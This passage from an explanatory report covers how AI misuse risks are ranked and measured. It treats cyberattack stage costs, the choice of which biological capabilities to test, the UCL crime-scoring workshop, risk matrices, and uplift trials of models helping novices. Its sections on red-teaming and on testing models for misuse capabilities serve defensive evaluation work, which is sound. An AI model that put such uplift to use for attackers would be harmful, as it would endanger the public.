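The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers most. Besides analysing the Mandiant data, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the days of labour and direct expenses needed to repeat each stage of 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. Each expert took two attacks and assumed that a median-skilled Google specialist would do the work without AI. The researchers converted the labour to dollars at $500,000 a year and counted any stage that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck.

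| Stage | Average share of resources | Cases in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious code) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (stealing or destroying data) | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

These shares limit how much any one capability can reduce the cost of an attack. If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, an average attack would still cost about 64% as much as before, and the budget for 100 attacks would pay for about 156. Reconnaissance would then make up 30% of the cost. Developers have to repeat the analysis as models improve, because removing one obstacle makes the others relatively more important.

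The estimates are rough because no more than two experts estimated any one case, and a single attack, SolarWinds, raised the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. A more important limitation is that the imagined attacker is a Google specialist. A stage that takes 5% of a specialist's budget may be impossible for a novice, so the table is a better guide to what would save experts money than to what would enable novices to carry out attacks. A developer worried about novices should repeat the exercise with a novice as the imagined attacker.

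Rodriguez and colleagues then matched 50 practice challenges to the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11, a score later models have long surpassed. More usefully, they found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected reconnaissance, evading detection and staying inside a network after breaking in.

### Which biological capabilities come first

Biologists debated dangerous research for decades before AI models could contribute to it. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) used those debates to decide which capabilities to test in models that work with biological data.

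They recommend testing models for capabilities rather than for knowledge of listed pathogens. A list of pathogens is easy to follow and still useful for controlling physical samples, but it goes out of date and can give false reassurance. Modern biotechnology can also transfer traits between organisms, so the danger may come from an organism that isn't on the list.

Pannu and colleagues would first test for capabilities that could help create a transmissible agent able to cause a pandemic in people, or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants. Toxins and non-transmissible diseases can kill many people, but they don't keep spreading. Pannu and colleagues admit that this priority departs from ordinary laboratory safety, which focuses more on common, smaller accidents.

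Their list comes from a 2024 US government policy on risky research. The list pairs 13 worrying research outcomes with AI capabilities that might contribute to them, and gives priority to the four outcomes that concern pathogens with pandemic potential. These include making a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading human immunity. Scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the example capabilities when the list was published.

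In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) give more weight to unskilled attackers. These attackers are more likely than experts to attempt a biological attack, have more to gain from a model's help, and can still do substantial harm with a cruder agent. The disagreement is partly about which models to test. Specialised design tools mostly suit people with scientific training, whereas anyone can question a chatbot. A chatbot developer who adopted the pandemic list unchanged would spend too little time on the basic questions a novice would ask.

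*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives high priority to capabilities that defeat an existing safeguard, such as the screening of DNA orders, or that reduce human oversight. This fits well with crime scripts, because a working safeguard is by definition a step that currently stops people.

### Units that are too coarse or too fine

Cornish warned against "premature abstraction" and advised starting with particular cases. In his example, the categories narrow from theft to robbery, then to robbery from the person, and finally to mugging on the subway. Crimes that share a legal name can require different skills and have different weak points. "Cyber-offence" is about as broad as "theft", and a single score for it could hide the fact that a model is excellent at reconnaissance and poor at everything else.

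Very small units cause a different problem, by making test results easy to misread. Ackerman and colleagues divided bacterial attacks into 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks, and collected 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. They cut these to 1,361, partly by removing duplicates and questions that people could easily answer without AI. They warn against simply counting correct answers. A model might fail 75% of a test while its answers to the other 25% together gave nearly complete instructions for one dangerous task. And if twenty questions depend on the same skill, a single improvement in that skill can be counted twenty times.

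It is usually best to list capabilities as tasks. Each task should be narrow enough to involve one main obstacle for one kind of offender, and broad enough that success would bring the offender noticeably closer to the harm. Individual questions can then serve as evidence about the task.

### Inherited lists and unimagined harms

Borrowing an older list saves work, and the US research policy drew on years of expert debate, but the older list's omissions carry over to the new one. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) uses the capabilities from Pannu and colleagues to sort pathogen data into five levels of risk. When one list is drawn from another, their agreement is weak evidence that either is complete.

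Lists by technical specialists tend to leave out the non-technical steps. Ackerman and colleagues include choosing a target and avoiding the police, and report that models gave substantial operational help in their earlier experiments. They also include the decision to attempt an attack, since access to a capable model might give someone the confidence to try. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which was sceptical of popular fears, similarly called for analysis of the whole chain of steps, including access to materials and laboratories.

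Harms that nobody has imagined are harder to include. Zhang points out that the standard cyberattack frameworks describe behaviour that defenders have already observed. Few biological attacks have been observed, and Ackerman and colleagues know of no test designer who has planned or carried one out. They asked eight non-specialists as well as seven experts to write questions, which probably widened the range of questions. A determined attacker may still think of something else.

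Open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for any harmful use, can uncover some of what the scripts miss, but the findings help only if somebody adds them to the list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on having a way to add them and another 0% on having a defined method of modelling risk.

### Capabilities that matter only in combination

A model may look harmless in tests of individual skills but still be dangerous when it combines those skills or works with other tools. Pannu and colleagues found that none of the small studies then available had examined "stacked" systems, in which a chatbot operates biological design software or laboratory robots.

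Testing each step of a crime separately can understate how much a model helps an offender. Suppose a crime has five independent steps, and an offender has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance for one step to 90%, the overall chance is still below 6%, and a tester who examined each step separately might reasonably call the help modest. If the model raises all five to 90%, the overall chance is 59%.

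Real crimes are less orderly than a chain of steps, because offenders can retry a step or avoid it. Ackerman and colleagues chose "schema" over "chain" because biological attacks involve loops and alternative routes. A model that can't help with one step might still suggest a way around it.

The list therefore needs to include whole sequences as well as single tasks. Sequences take a lot of work to test, so it makes sense to test the single tasks first and run the full sequence where a model has weakened several obstacles in the same script. Tasks that appear in many scripts, such as impersonating a trusted person, are also worth testing early because one result informs several threat models.

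## Scoring misuses and combining the scores into a ranking

Crime scripts produce a list of worrying tasks but don't rank them. Ranking requires deciding what makes one misuse worse than another, scoring each misuse, and combining the scores. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at University College London (UCL), provides a complete example. It describes a two-day workshop in February 2019 at which people from universities, government, the police and industry ranked the ways criminals might exploit AI. They ranked whole crimes rather than a model's capabilities, but the arithmetic would be the same for either.

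### The delegates and the four criteria

The organisers first collected examples from academic papers, the news and even fiction, which they treated as a guide to what people fear. They invited 31 delegates: 14 from academia, 10 from the public sector, including the Home Office and the National Crime Agency, and 7 from companies in fields such as AI, finance and retail. Most worked in Britain. The delegates looked up to 15 years ahead and could include acts that weren't yet illegal, since laws might change. They worked in groups of four to six with mixed backgrounds and scored each crime on four criteria:

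- Harm: damage to victims or to society, including terror.
- Criminal profit: how far the crime achieves the offender's aim, which might be money, terror or the ruin of someone's reputation.
- Achievability: how feasible the crime is, given the state of the technology, its availability and the practical difficulties of data and engineering.
- Defeatability: how hard it is to prevent the crime, detect it or make it unprofitable. A high score means hard to defeat.

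The groups scored each criterion separately. For example, they judged harm as if the crime had succeeded, so that a difficult crime didn't lose points twice. Harm and profit still overlap. A terrorist's profit is the damage itself, while a blackmailer wants money and may destroy a reputation in the process.

### From sticky notes to a severity score

For each criterion, a group had a grid of 16 squares, arranged in seven columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on the grid, from least worrying on the left to most worrying on the right. They moved the notes as new crimes came up. This is a simple form of Q-sorting, a method from psychology. With only one square at each end and four in the middle, people spend their time picking out the extremes instead of arguing over which of two middling crimes is slightly worse.

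After the workshop, the researchers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same, and averaged the groups' scores. They then standardised the averages: for each criterion they subtracted the mean of all the crimes and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A score of 0 is therefore average for this set of crimes, and +1 is one standard deviation worse than average. They combined the four scores with a formula:

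severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum represents the likelihood that offenders could carry out the crime successfully, and the second represents its impact. The severity is the smaller sum, so a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and damaging. To avoid false precision, the researchers then sorted the crimes into eight levels and advised readers to treat crimes on the same level as about equally worrying.

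The paper contains some inconsistent numbers. The text gives six groups of delegates, while the caption to the main chart gives five. Six is more plausible, because five groups of at most six people would leave out one of the 31 delegates. The researchers also count 18 crimes but describe 20, the number in UCL's press release, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020).

A more serious limitation is that standardised scores are relative. If the organisers had added five trivial crimes to the list, every other crime would have looked worse without changing. The grid also records the order of the crimes but not how far apart they are. The most harmful crime gets +3 whether it is twice or a thousand times as harmful as the next one, and that difference matters in a list that includes both fraud and biological weapons.

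### The six crimes of greatest concern

| Crime | What raised its score | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio or video impersonation | High on all four criteria; changes in public behaviour may be the only defence | Profit was the lowest of its four scores |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | Very harmful and achievable; one person could use many vehicles | Barriers and traffic restrictions can stop them |
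| Tailored phishing | Profitable, achievable and hard to stop | Harm only just above average |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Harmful, profitable and hard to prevent in complex systems | Attackers need detailed knowledge of the system, or access to it |
| Large-scale blackmail | Profitable; victims are reluctant to come forward | Average harm; needs a lot of data and several AI methods |
| AI-written fake news | Harmful and achievable; hard to separate from real news | Little direct profit |

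Impersonation ranked first overall. One scenario the delegates imagined was a fraudster who video-calls elderly parents, poses as their child and asks for money. Greatrix notes in *AI enabled future crime*, a summary for the Police Foundation, that criminals in Mexico had already tried this with actors.

The middle group contained military robots, "snake oil" (selling fake AI products), data poisoning, automated cyberattacks, attack drones, locking people out of online services, tricking face recognition, and manipulating financial markets. The lowest group contained exploiting biased algorithms, small burglar robots, evading AI detection, fake reviews, stalking, and art forgery.

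Phishing and blackmail rank in the top six largely because the formula counts profit as part of a crime's impact. The delegates rated the harm from blackmail as only average. Profit arguably belongs under likelihood, since a lucrative crime attracts more offenders. Harm alone would then limit the severity score, and both crimes would drop to around the average.

An AI developer also couldn't adopt this list unchanged. Several of the crimes are attacks on AI systems, and snake oil needs no working AI, which is partly why it scored high on achievability. None of the four criteria measures uplift, so a crime can rank high because it is already easy and damaging, even if a new model would hardly affect it.

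### One score for three kinds of defence

Defeatability combines prevention, detection and unprofitability, which involve different people acting at different times. Concrete barriers stop a vehicle before it hits anyone. Police can investigate blackmail only after a victim reports it. A bank that delays a payment may make a phishing attack worthless even though the victim received and believed the message. Two crimes with the same defeatability score might need different responses, so the score is not much help in choosing a response.

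The timing of detection matters most for severe harms. A bank may still recover a fraudulent payment detected the next day, but detecting a pathogen the day after its release doesn't undo the release. Yet either crime could get a middling score if it is easy to detect and impossible to prevent.

A similar problem arises in failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method for finding weaknesses in a product. Engineers multiply a severity rank by other ranks, including one for how easily they can detect the fault. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that better detection can greatly reduce the resulting number without reducing the hazard. The objection is weaker for crime, because a criminal who expects to get caught may not try, whereas a brake fault is no less likely to occur because engineers can detect it. But the objection applies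 fully to attackers who don't care whether anyone identifies them afterwards.

The definition also includes the burden of the defence. The organisers asked whether a company such as Google could block the crime unobtrusively, or whether every computer user in the world would need a biometric scanner. That is a sensible question about burden, but an unobtrusive defence may still work badly. Scorers could keep more information by recording separately who can act, at which stage, how well the defence works and how much of a burden it imposes.

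### Minimum, sum, product or floor

The choice of formula can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the scores. Suppose misuse A scores 0.5 on likelihood and 3.0 on impact, while misuse B scores 1.3 on both. A ranks first if the two scores are added (3.5 against 2.6), but B ranks first if they are multiplied (1.69 against 1.5).

| Rule | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of the two scores | 0.5 | 1.3 | B |
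| Sum | 3.5 | 2.6 | A |
| Product | 1.5 | 1.69 | B |
| Floor of 1.0 on each score | Eliminated | Kept | B |

A might be a biological attack and B an ordinary fraud. Under the minimum rule, A's impact makes no difference once it exceeds 0.5, so A would rank the same if it were ten times as deadly. That suits someone who wants to set aside far-fetched scenarios, but it handles rare catastrophes poorly. The sum has the opposite weakness, because a high enough impact score can push a misuse up the ranking even if hardly anyone could carry it out.

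The UCL formula uses both rules, since it adds scores within each pair before taking the minimum. A crime that is nearly impossible to commit (−2 on achievability) but also nearly impossible to stop (+2 on defeatability) gets a total of 0, which is average. Evading AI detection was a crime of this type, as the delegates weren't persuaded that it was achievable but rated it hard to defeat more or less by definition.

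Multiplying standardised scores can produce a wrong ranking because below-average scores are negative. A misuse that scored −2 on both likelihood and impact would get a product of +4 and rank above both A and B. The usual calculation of risk, probability times harm, requires real quantities, such as a 2% chance per year of an attack that would kill 5,000 people, which gives an expected 100 deaths a year.

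Adding can do the same job if the scores are logarithms, as on an earthquake scale, where each step represents a tenfold increase. If A's and B's scores were logarithms of this kind, A's expected harm would be about eight times B's, and adding the scores would correctly rank A first. But the UCL scores came from positions on a grid, and Krisper points out that ranks of this kind support only statements about order. Few people would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but multiplying them seems reasonable once they are labelled 3 and 2. The minimum rule has the same problem, because it assumes that one point of likelihood is comparable to one point of impact.

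Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate the quantities themselves. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, uses a model with six parameters. These include the number of people with the resources and intent to attempt an attack, their rates of success, the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. The estimates draw on past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. Separate parameters make the assumptions easy to challenge one at a time, but the model multiplies the estimates together, so their errors multiply too. If all six were three times too high, the result would be 729 times too high.

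Evaluators may also be tempted to save effort by having a language model produce the numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes prompts that ask a language model to play various experts and estimate how AI affects cybercrime. The prompts include a warning that the model has been overconfident in the past, and they discourage round numbers. A resulting estimate of 37% is more specific than "medium" but not necessarily better informed.

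A floor avoids arithmetic between criteria. The analyst sets a minimum for each criterion, discards any misuse that falls short, and ranks the rest. Shevlane and colleagues' definition of extreme harm works as a floor. Floors are easy to explain, but a misuse just below a minimum is excluded however bad it is in other respects. In the example, a floor of 1.0 eliminates A, while a floor of 0.4 would keep both.

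Minimum scores for achievability need the most care in AI, since each new model may make a previously unrealistic misuse feasible. It would be reasonable to set a low minimum that removes only clearly impossible misuses, keep those on a list to reassess for the next model, and estimate probability and harm for the rest. Where the judgements are only rough ranks, publishing the separate scores is safer than relying on any one formula. A misuse that ranks near the top under several formulas is a stronger candidate for priority than one that does so only under a particular formula.

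### The faults of risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of an explicit formula. This is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell has a colour or label, such as green for acceptable and red for urgent. The matrix still combines the scores by a rule, though the rule is less visible than in a formula.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyses risk matrices mathematically and identifies four faults. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%, because very different risks end up in the same cell. They can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Their categories are a poor basis for allocating resources. They also depend on subjective judgements, so two users may rate the same risks in opposite ways.

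Krisper illustrates the second fault with a comparison by Cox and colleagues based on an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spills count as frequent, but the one-ounce spill counts as negligible and gets a medium rating, while the ten-pound spill gets a high one. Over a week the first machine spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

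Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that common hazards are mild and severe ones are rare. In such cases, they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI misuse looks much like this. Scam messages are common and each does too little harm to notice, though the total harm is enormous, while mass-casualty attacks are rare and catastrophic. A developer who uses a matrix for both is therefore using it where it works worst.

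People also fill in matrices badly. A review of oil-industry papers, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), found that most had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones. The evidence is mixed on whether matrices are a good way to show risks to busy people, which defenders can say is their main purpose. In two online experiments with 2,699 people, *How People Understand Risk Matrices* found that matrices were not always better than plain text, although labels showing that a scale's steps were unequal did help.

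### Spending first where defence is easy

The UCL formula gives a crime extra points for being hard to defeat. That makes sense for ranking concern, but someone deciding how to spend a budget may want to favour crimes that are easier to defeat. Caldwell and colleagues suggest comparing harm with defeatability and looking first at crimes that are very harmful and relatively easy to defeat. Driverless vehicles and attack drones both fit. Attack drones ranked only in the middle group for concern, partly because physical barriers can often stop them, but this also makes defending against them a promising use of money.

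Suppose one threat causes £100 million of harm a year and another causes £30 million. If £1 million of protection would reduce the first by 2% or the second by 50%, it would prevent £2 million of harm from the first or £15 million from the second. The money would do more good against the smaller threat, even though the larger one deserves more concern.

But easy defences may already be in place. Cities had installed barriers against vehicles with human drivers before the workshop, so adding more might achieve little. The budget-holder needs to know how much harm an extra pound of spending would prevent, and neither the harm score nor the defeatability score measures that.

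The answer also depends on who is spending. An AI developer can't put up street barriers, but it can restrict a model, which Anderljung and Hazell argued makes most sense where later measures work badly. A high defeatability score can therefore be a reason for a city council to spend elsewhere and for a developer to act, if the developer's safeguard would work.

### Disagreement, news and single victims

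The researchers had too few groups to analyse disagreement in detail, so they reported averages with the range of the middle half of the groups' scores. The range can reveal disputes that an average hides. If three groups gave a crime +3 and three gave it −3, it would average 0, the same as a crime that all six groups scored 0. The disputed crime is a much better candidate for further investigation.

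Some disagreement probably came from the questions. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that the crimes varied in scale and that people could interpret the criteria differently. They doubt that the "profit" of a terrorist attack is comparable with the profit of embezzlement. They are also unsure how to weight the four criteria, and they describe their ranking as only broadly indicative.

Current events also influenced the results. During the workshop, news broke that OpenAI was holding back GPT-2, which seemed to confirm that AI could write fake news. Attackers had driven vehicles into crowds in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York in the previous three years, and driverless vehicles ranked in the top six even though none were fully autonomous yet. The researchers thought that worries about election interference and disinformation had shaped the discussion. News alone didn't determine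 the rankings, though. Drones had seriously disrupted Gatwick Airport in 2018, but attack drones still ranked in the middle group. A later comparison with recorded crime can show which of these worries were well founded.

The researchers call crimes such as AI-assisted stalking "extremely damaging", but the delegates gave it a low harm rating on the grounds that each offence concerns one person and can't operate at scale. This confuses how many people one offender can harm with how much harm the crime does in total. One fraudster with 100,000 victims and 100,000 stalkers with one victim each affect the same number of people, and the stalkers may do far more damage to each victim. A general-purpose model could help all 100,000 stalkers at once.

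Better data would help correct this bias, but they are scarce. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic figures on how common and severe it is are limited. Until such figures exist, scorers can at least record separate estimates of harm per victim, victims per offender and the likely number of offenders.

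### Two later rankings

The largest recent exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers AI risks in general, including accidents and economic effects. It used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative person to sway the rest, as can happen in group discussions like those at UCL. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

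The experts considered 24 risks, three of which concern deliberate misuse. For each risk in their own field, they estimated the harm over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Unlike the UCL grid, this method lets an expert indicate that the harm will probably be moderate but might be catastrophic.

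That is useful because risks with the same average severity can differ in their chance of catastrophe. The experts gave "weapons and cyberattacks" and "competitive dynamics" (the pressure on developers to race one another) the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but put the chance of catastrophe at 21.0% for the first and 16.6% for the second. The five highest averages ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49, so the exact order of those risks means very little.

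These percentages measure what the experts believe, not how often such catastrophes happen. The participants were risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters do. The rankings also depended on the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have been more prominent in people's minds.

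The categories are too broad for choosing tests. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both state programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary software. A model's help with a biological weapon could belong in that category or under "dangerous capabilities". The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, includes humiliating and sexual imagery in the fraud category, so a single score covers both stolen deposits and faked nude photographs. Saeri and colleagues asked how much "pragmatic" measures would reduce each risk (the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%), but not which measures would work or what they would cost.

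RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, took a much narrower approach. Their *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) covers AI tools for biology, such as software that designs proteins or predicts how a virus might mutate. The researchers found 1,131 tools, shortlisted 367 that might have advanced capabilities, and scored 57. They scored each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the results.

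RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "red", indicating high concern, and 15 "amber", to be followed up case by case. More than 60% of the red tools were open source. Nearly one in four of the 57 were red, but the researchers had deliberately picked a varied set of advanced tools, so this proportion can't be used to estimate how many of the other thousand or so are dangerous.

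| | UCL workshop | Delphi study | Biological tools index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | Crimes | Broad AI risks | Individual tools |
| Judgements | Relative position on four criteria | Probabilities of five levels of harm | Capability for misuse; maturity and availability |
| Result | Eight levels of concern | Average severity and chance of catastrophe | Three levels of action |
| Main omission | Uplift from AI | Which countermeasures work | Who would attack, and how |

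The index is the most practical of the three for deciding what to test, because each score applies to a tool that an evaluator can examine. Zakaria presents it as a first filter and recommends urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools. Zakaria also thinks future versions should add threat modelling and a cost-benefit analysis. Without a threat model, a red rating means that a tool is powerful and accessible, but not necessarily that any likely attacker could use it.

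Outsiders can't easily check the ratings. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't name the tools it scored. There is a good reason to withhold the names, since a public list of the most dangerous tools would save an attacker some work, but it prevents other researchers from challenging a particular score. The ratings also go out of date quickly, as most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is now building an observatory that will look for new tools and update the assessments continuously. Only trusted government users will have access to the detailed results.

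## Measuring how much a model helps someone do harm

The UCL delegates scored achievability from what they already knew about the technology, and such informed opinion can be badly wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 153-person laboratory trial. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with AI models would complete the core procedure, against 12% of novices with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Evaluators therefore try to base achievability on tests, but different tests measure different things.

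### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence into three stages. At the plausibility stage, researchers find out whether a system can serve a particular malicious use even once. At the performance stage, they measure how well it does so. At the observed use stage, they look for people who actually use it that way. The framework covers only the likelihood of misuse and leaves severity to other work, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary.

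Researchers usually establish plausibility by red-teaming, and testers don't have to produce the harm itself. For example, a model that can design new harmless chemicals may plausibly be able to design harmful ones. Goldstein and Sastry also suggest a safety margin, under which a model that falls just short still counts as capable if better prompts, extra training or added tools could close the gap.

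Red-teaming is fairly quick and can take place before release. But a failed attempt is only weak evidence that a model can't do a harmful task, since even the wording of a request can affect the result. In one paper that Goldstein and Sastry cite, adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's answers. Testers can be more confident if they train the model to do the harmful task and it still fails, but this may create a more dangerous model, which they then have to keep secure. A company's own staff know the model best but may feel pressure to play down problems, while outside experts may have to sign agreements that discourage them from speaking publicly.

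Performance covers quality, reliability, cost and ease of use, all compared with the alternatives. A 2023 classroom exercise at MIT shows why the comparison is necessary. Students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the result attracted attention from policymakers and the press. Many people treated it as evidence of performance, but it was evidence only of plausibility, because nobody had checked whether the students could have done as well with Google.

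Some performance tests take place in the real world. Kreps and Kriner sent 7,132 American state legislators letters, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators' offices answered the AI letters only a few percent less often. This is good evidence about how well AI can fake public opinion, but researchers could not ethically run an equivalent experiment with a weapon.

Observing how people use a technology corrects mistaken ideas about who will misuse it and how. In the 1980s, American officials worried that publishing the source code for encryption would let the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Records of real misuse are incomplete because offenders conceal what they do, and for a new model they don't exist until after release. Until then, evaluators have to judge whether a misuse is achievable mostly from performance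 tests. Finding that a misuse is plausible justifies keeping it on the list, but gives little reason to rank it near the top.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | What the tester observes | Main advantage | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | The model's answers to a fixed set of questions | Cheap and easy to repeat | Treating knowledge as practical help |
| Automated task environment | Whether the model completes a task by itself | Includes planning and recovery from mistakes | Underrating a model that has poor supporting software |
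| Expert red-teaming | What a skilled person can get from the model | Can find unexpected dangers | Treating one success as typical |
| Controlled trial | How people perform with and without the model | Measures uplift directly | Missing a real effect because too few people take part or succeed |

Question benchmarks are the easiest to run on every new model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biologists in 2024 and later scored up to 60% higher than them. But benchmarks are often tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory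 tasks in November 2026, partly because older tests used charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of ordinary results.

In an automated task environment, the model has to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The Institute built a practice computer network with nine targets that together formed a multistage attack. The models it tested were increasingly able to reach the easiest of the first three targets but seldom reached the other two. Newer models are much more capable, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. These environments are well suited to testing for crimes that an AI agent could carry out alone, but they are less informative about crimes that require physical work by a person.

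Red-teamers can follow up on a surprising answer, which a fixed test doesn't allow. But an expert's success with a model doesn't show that a novice would succeed, or that the expert needed the model.

Controlled trials deal with both problems by randomly assigning people to groups with and without the model. Even so, two trials that both report "uplift" can have measured quite different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a technical term because the phrase doesn't specify the design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect.

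### What 4.7 times the odds means

In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (a set of laboratory instructions) for virus recovery. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. On the Institute's ten-point scale, a protocol that scores below 5 lacks something essential and counts as infeasible. The Institute tested selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check that the scale was realistic.

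Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described the result as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of the people with only the internet had written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.7 gives odds of 0.522 for people with the model, which is a probability of 34% (0.522 divided by 1.522). They would then be 3.4 times as likely to succeed as people with only the internet.

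The same odds ratio has very different consequences at other starting points:

| Success with the internet only | Success with the model | Increase in percentage points | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 | 1.1 |

"Almost five times more likely" is therefore roughly right only if nearly everyone without the model failed. For ranking misuses, the increase in percentage points is usually more useful, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. If 200 people attempted a task with a 1% success rate without the model, a model with this effect would raise the expected number of successes from two to nine. The size of the increase is also uncertain. If 10% of people would succeed without the model, the Institute's interval implies that anywhere from 24% to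 47% would succeed with it.

### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do the physical work. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt stand-in tasks that together represented making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models, but no instruction in the techniques. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

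Four people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with anything from a large hindrance to more than a doubling of the success rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

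Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes with some confidence in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there was no large effect. That is a fair reading, but it does not mean that there was no effect.

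### Why the two results are compatible

Low statistical power is only part of the explanation, because the effect on laboratory work was almost certainly smaller than the effect on writing. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the laboratory sequence by 4.7, about 25% of the model group would have finished, or 19 people rather than the four who did. The top of the trial's confidence interval corresponds to only about 17%.

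A protocol is text, which language models are built to produce, so a participant could do well at writing one by passing on most of the model's answer. In the laboratory, the participant also had to recognise the right materials, carry out delicate steps and notice when something had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

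*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* fits this pattern. In that 2026 study, 57 novices worked on computer-based biology problems, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models came from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, and both studies included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The laboratory participants also used Google's Gemini 2.5, among others, and gained access to GPT-5 in August 2025. The Institute's protocol study used models from October 2025 at the latest. A difference between model generations is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap.

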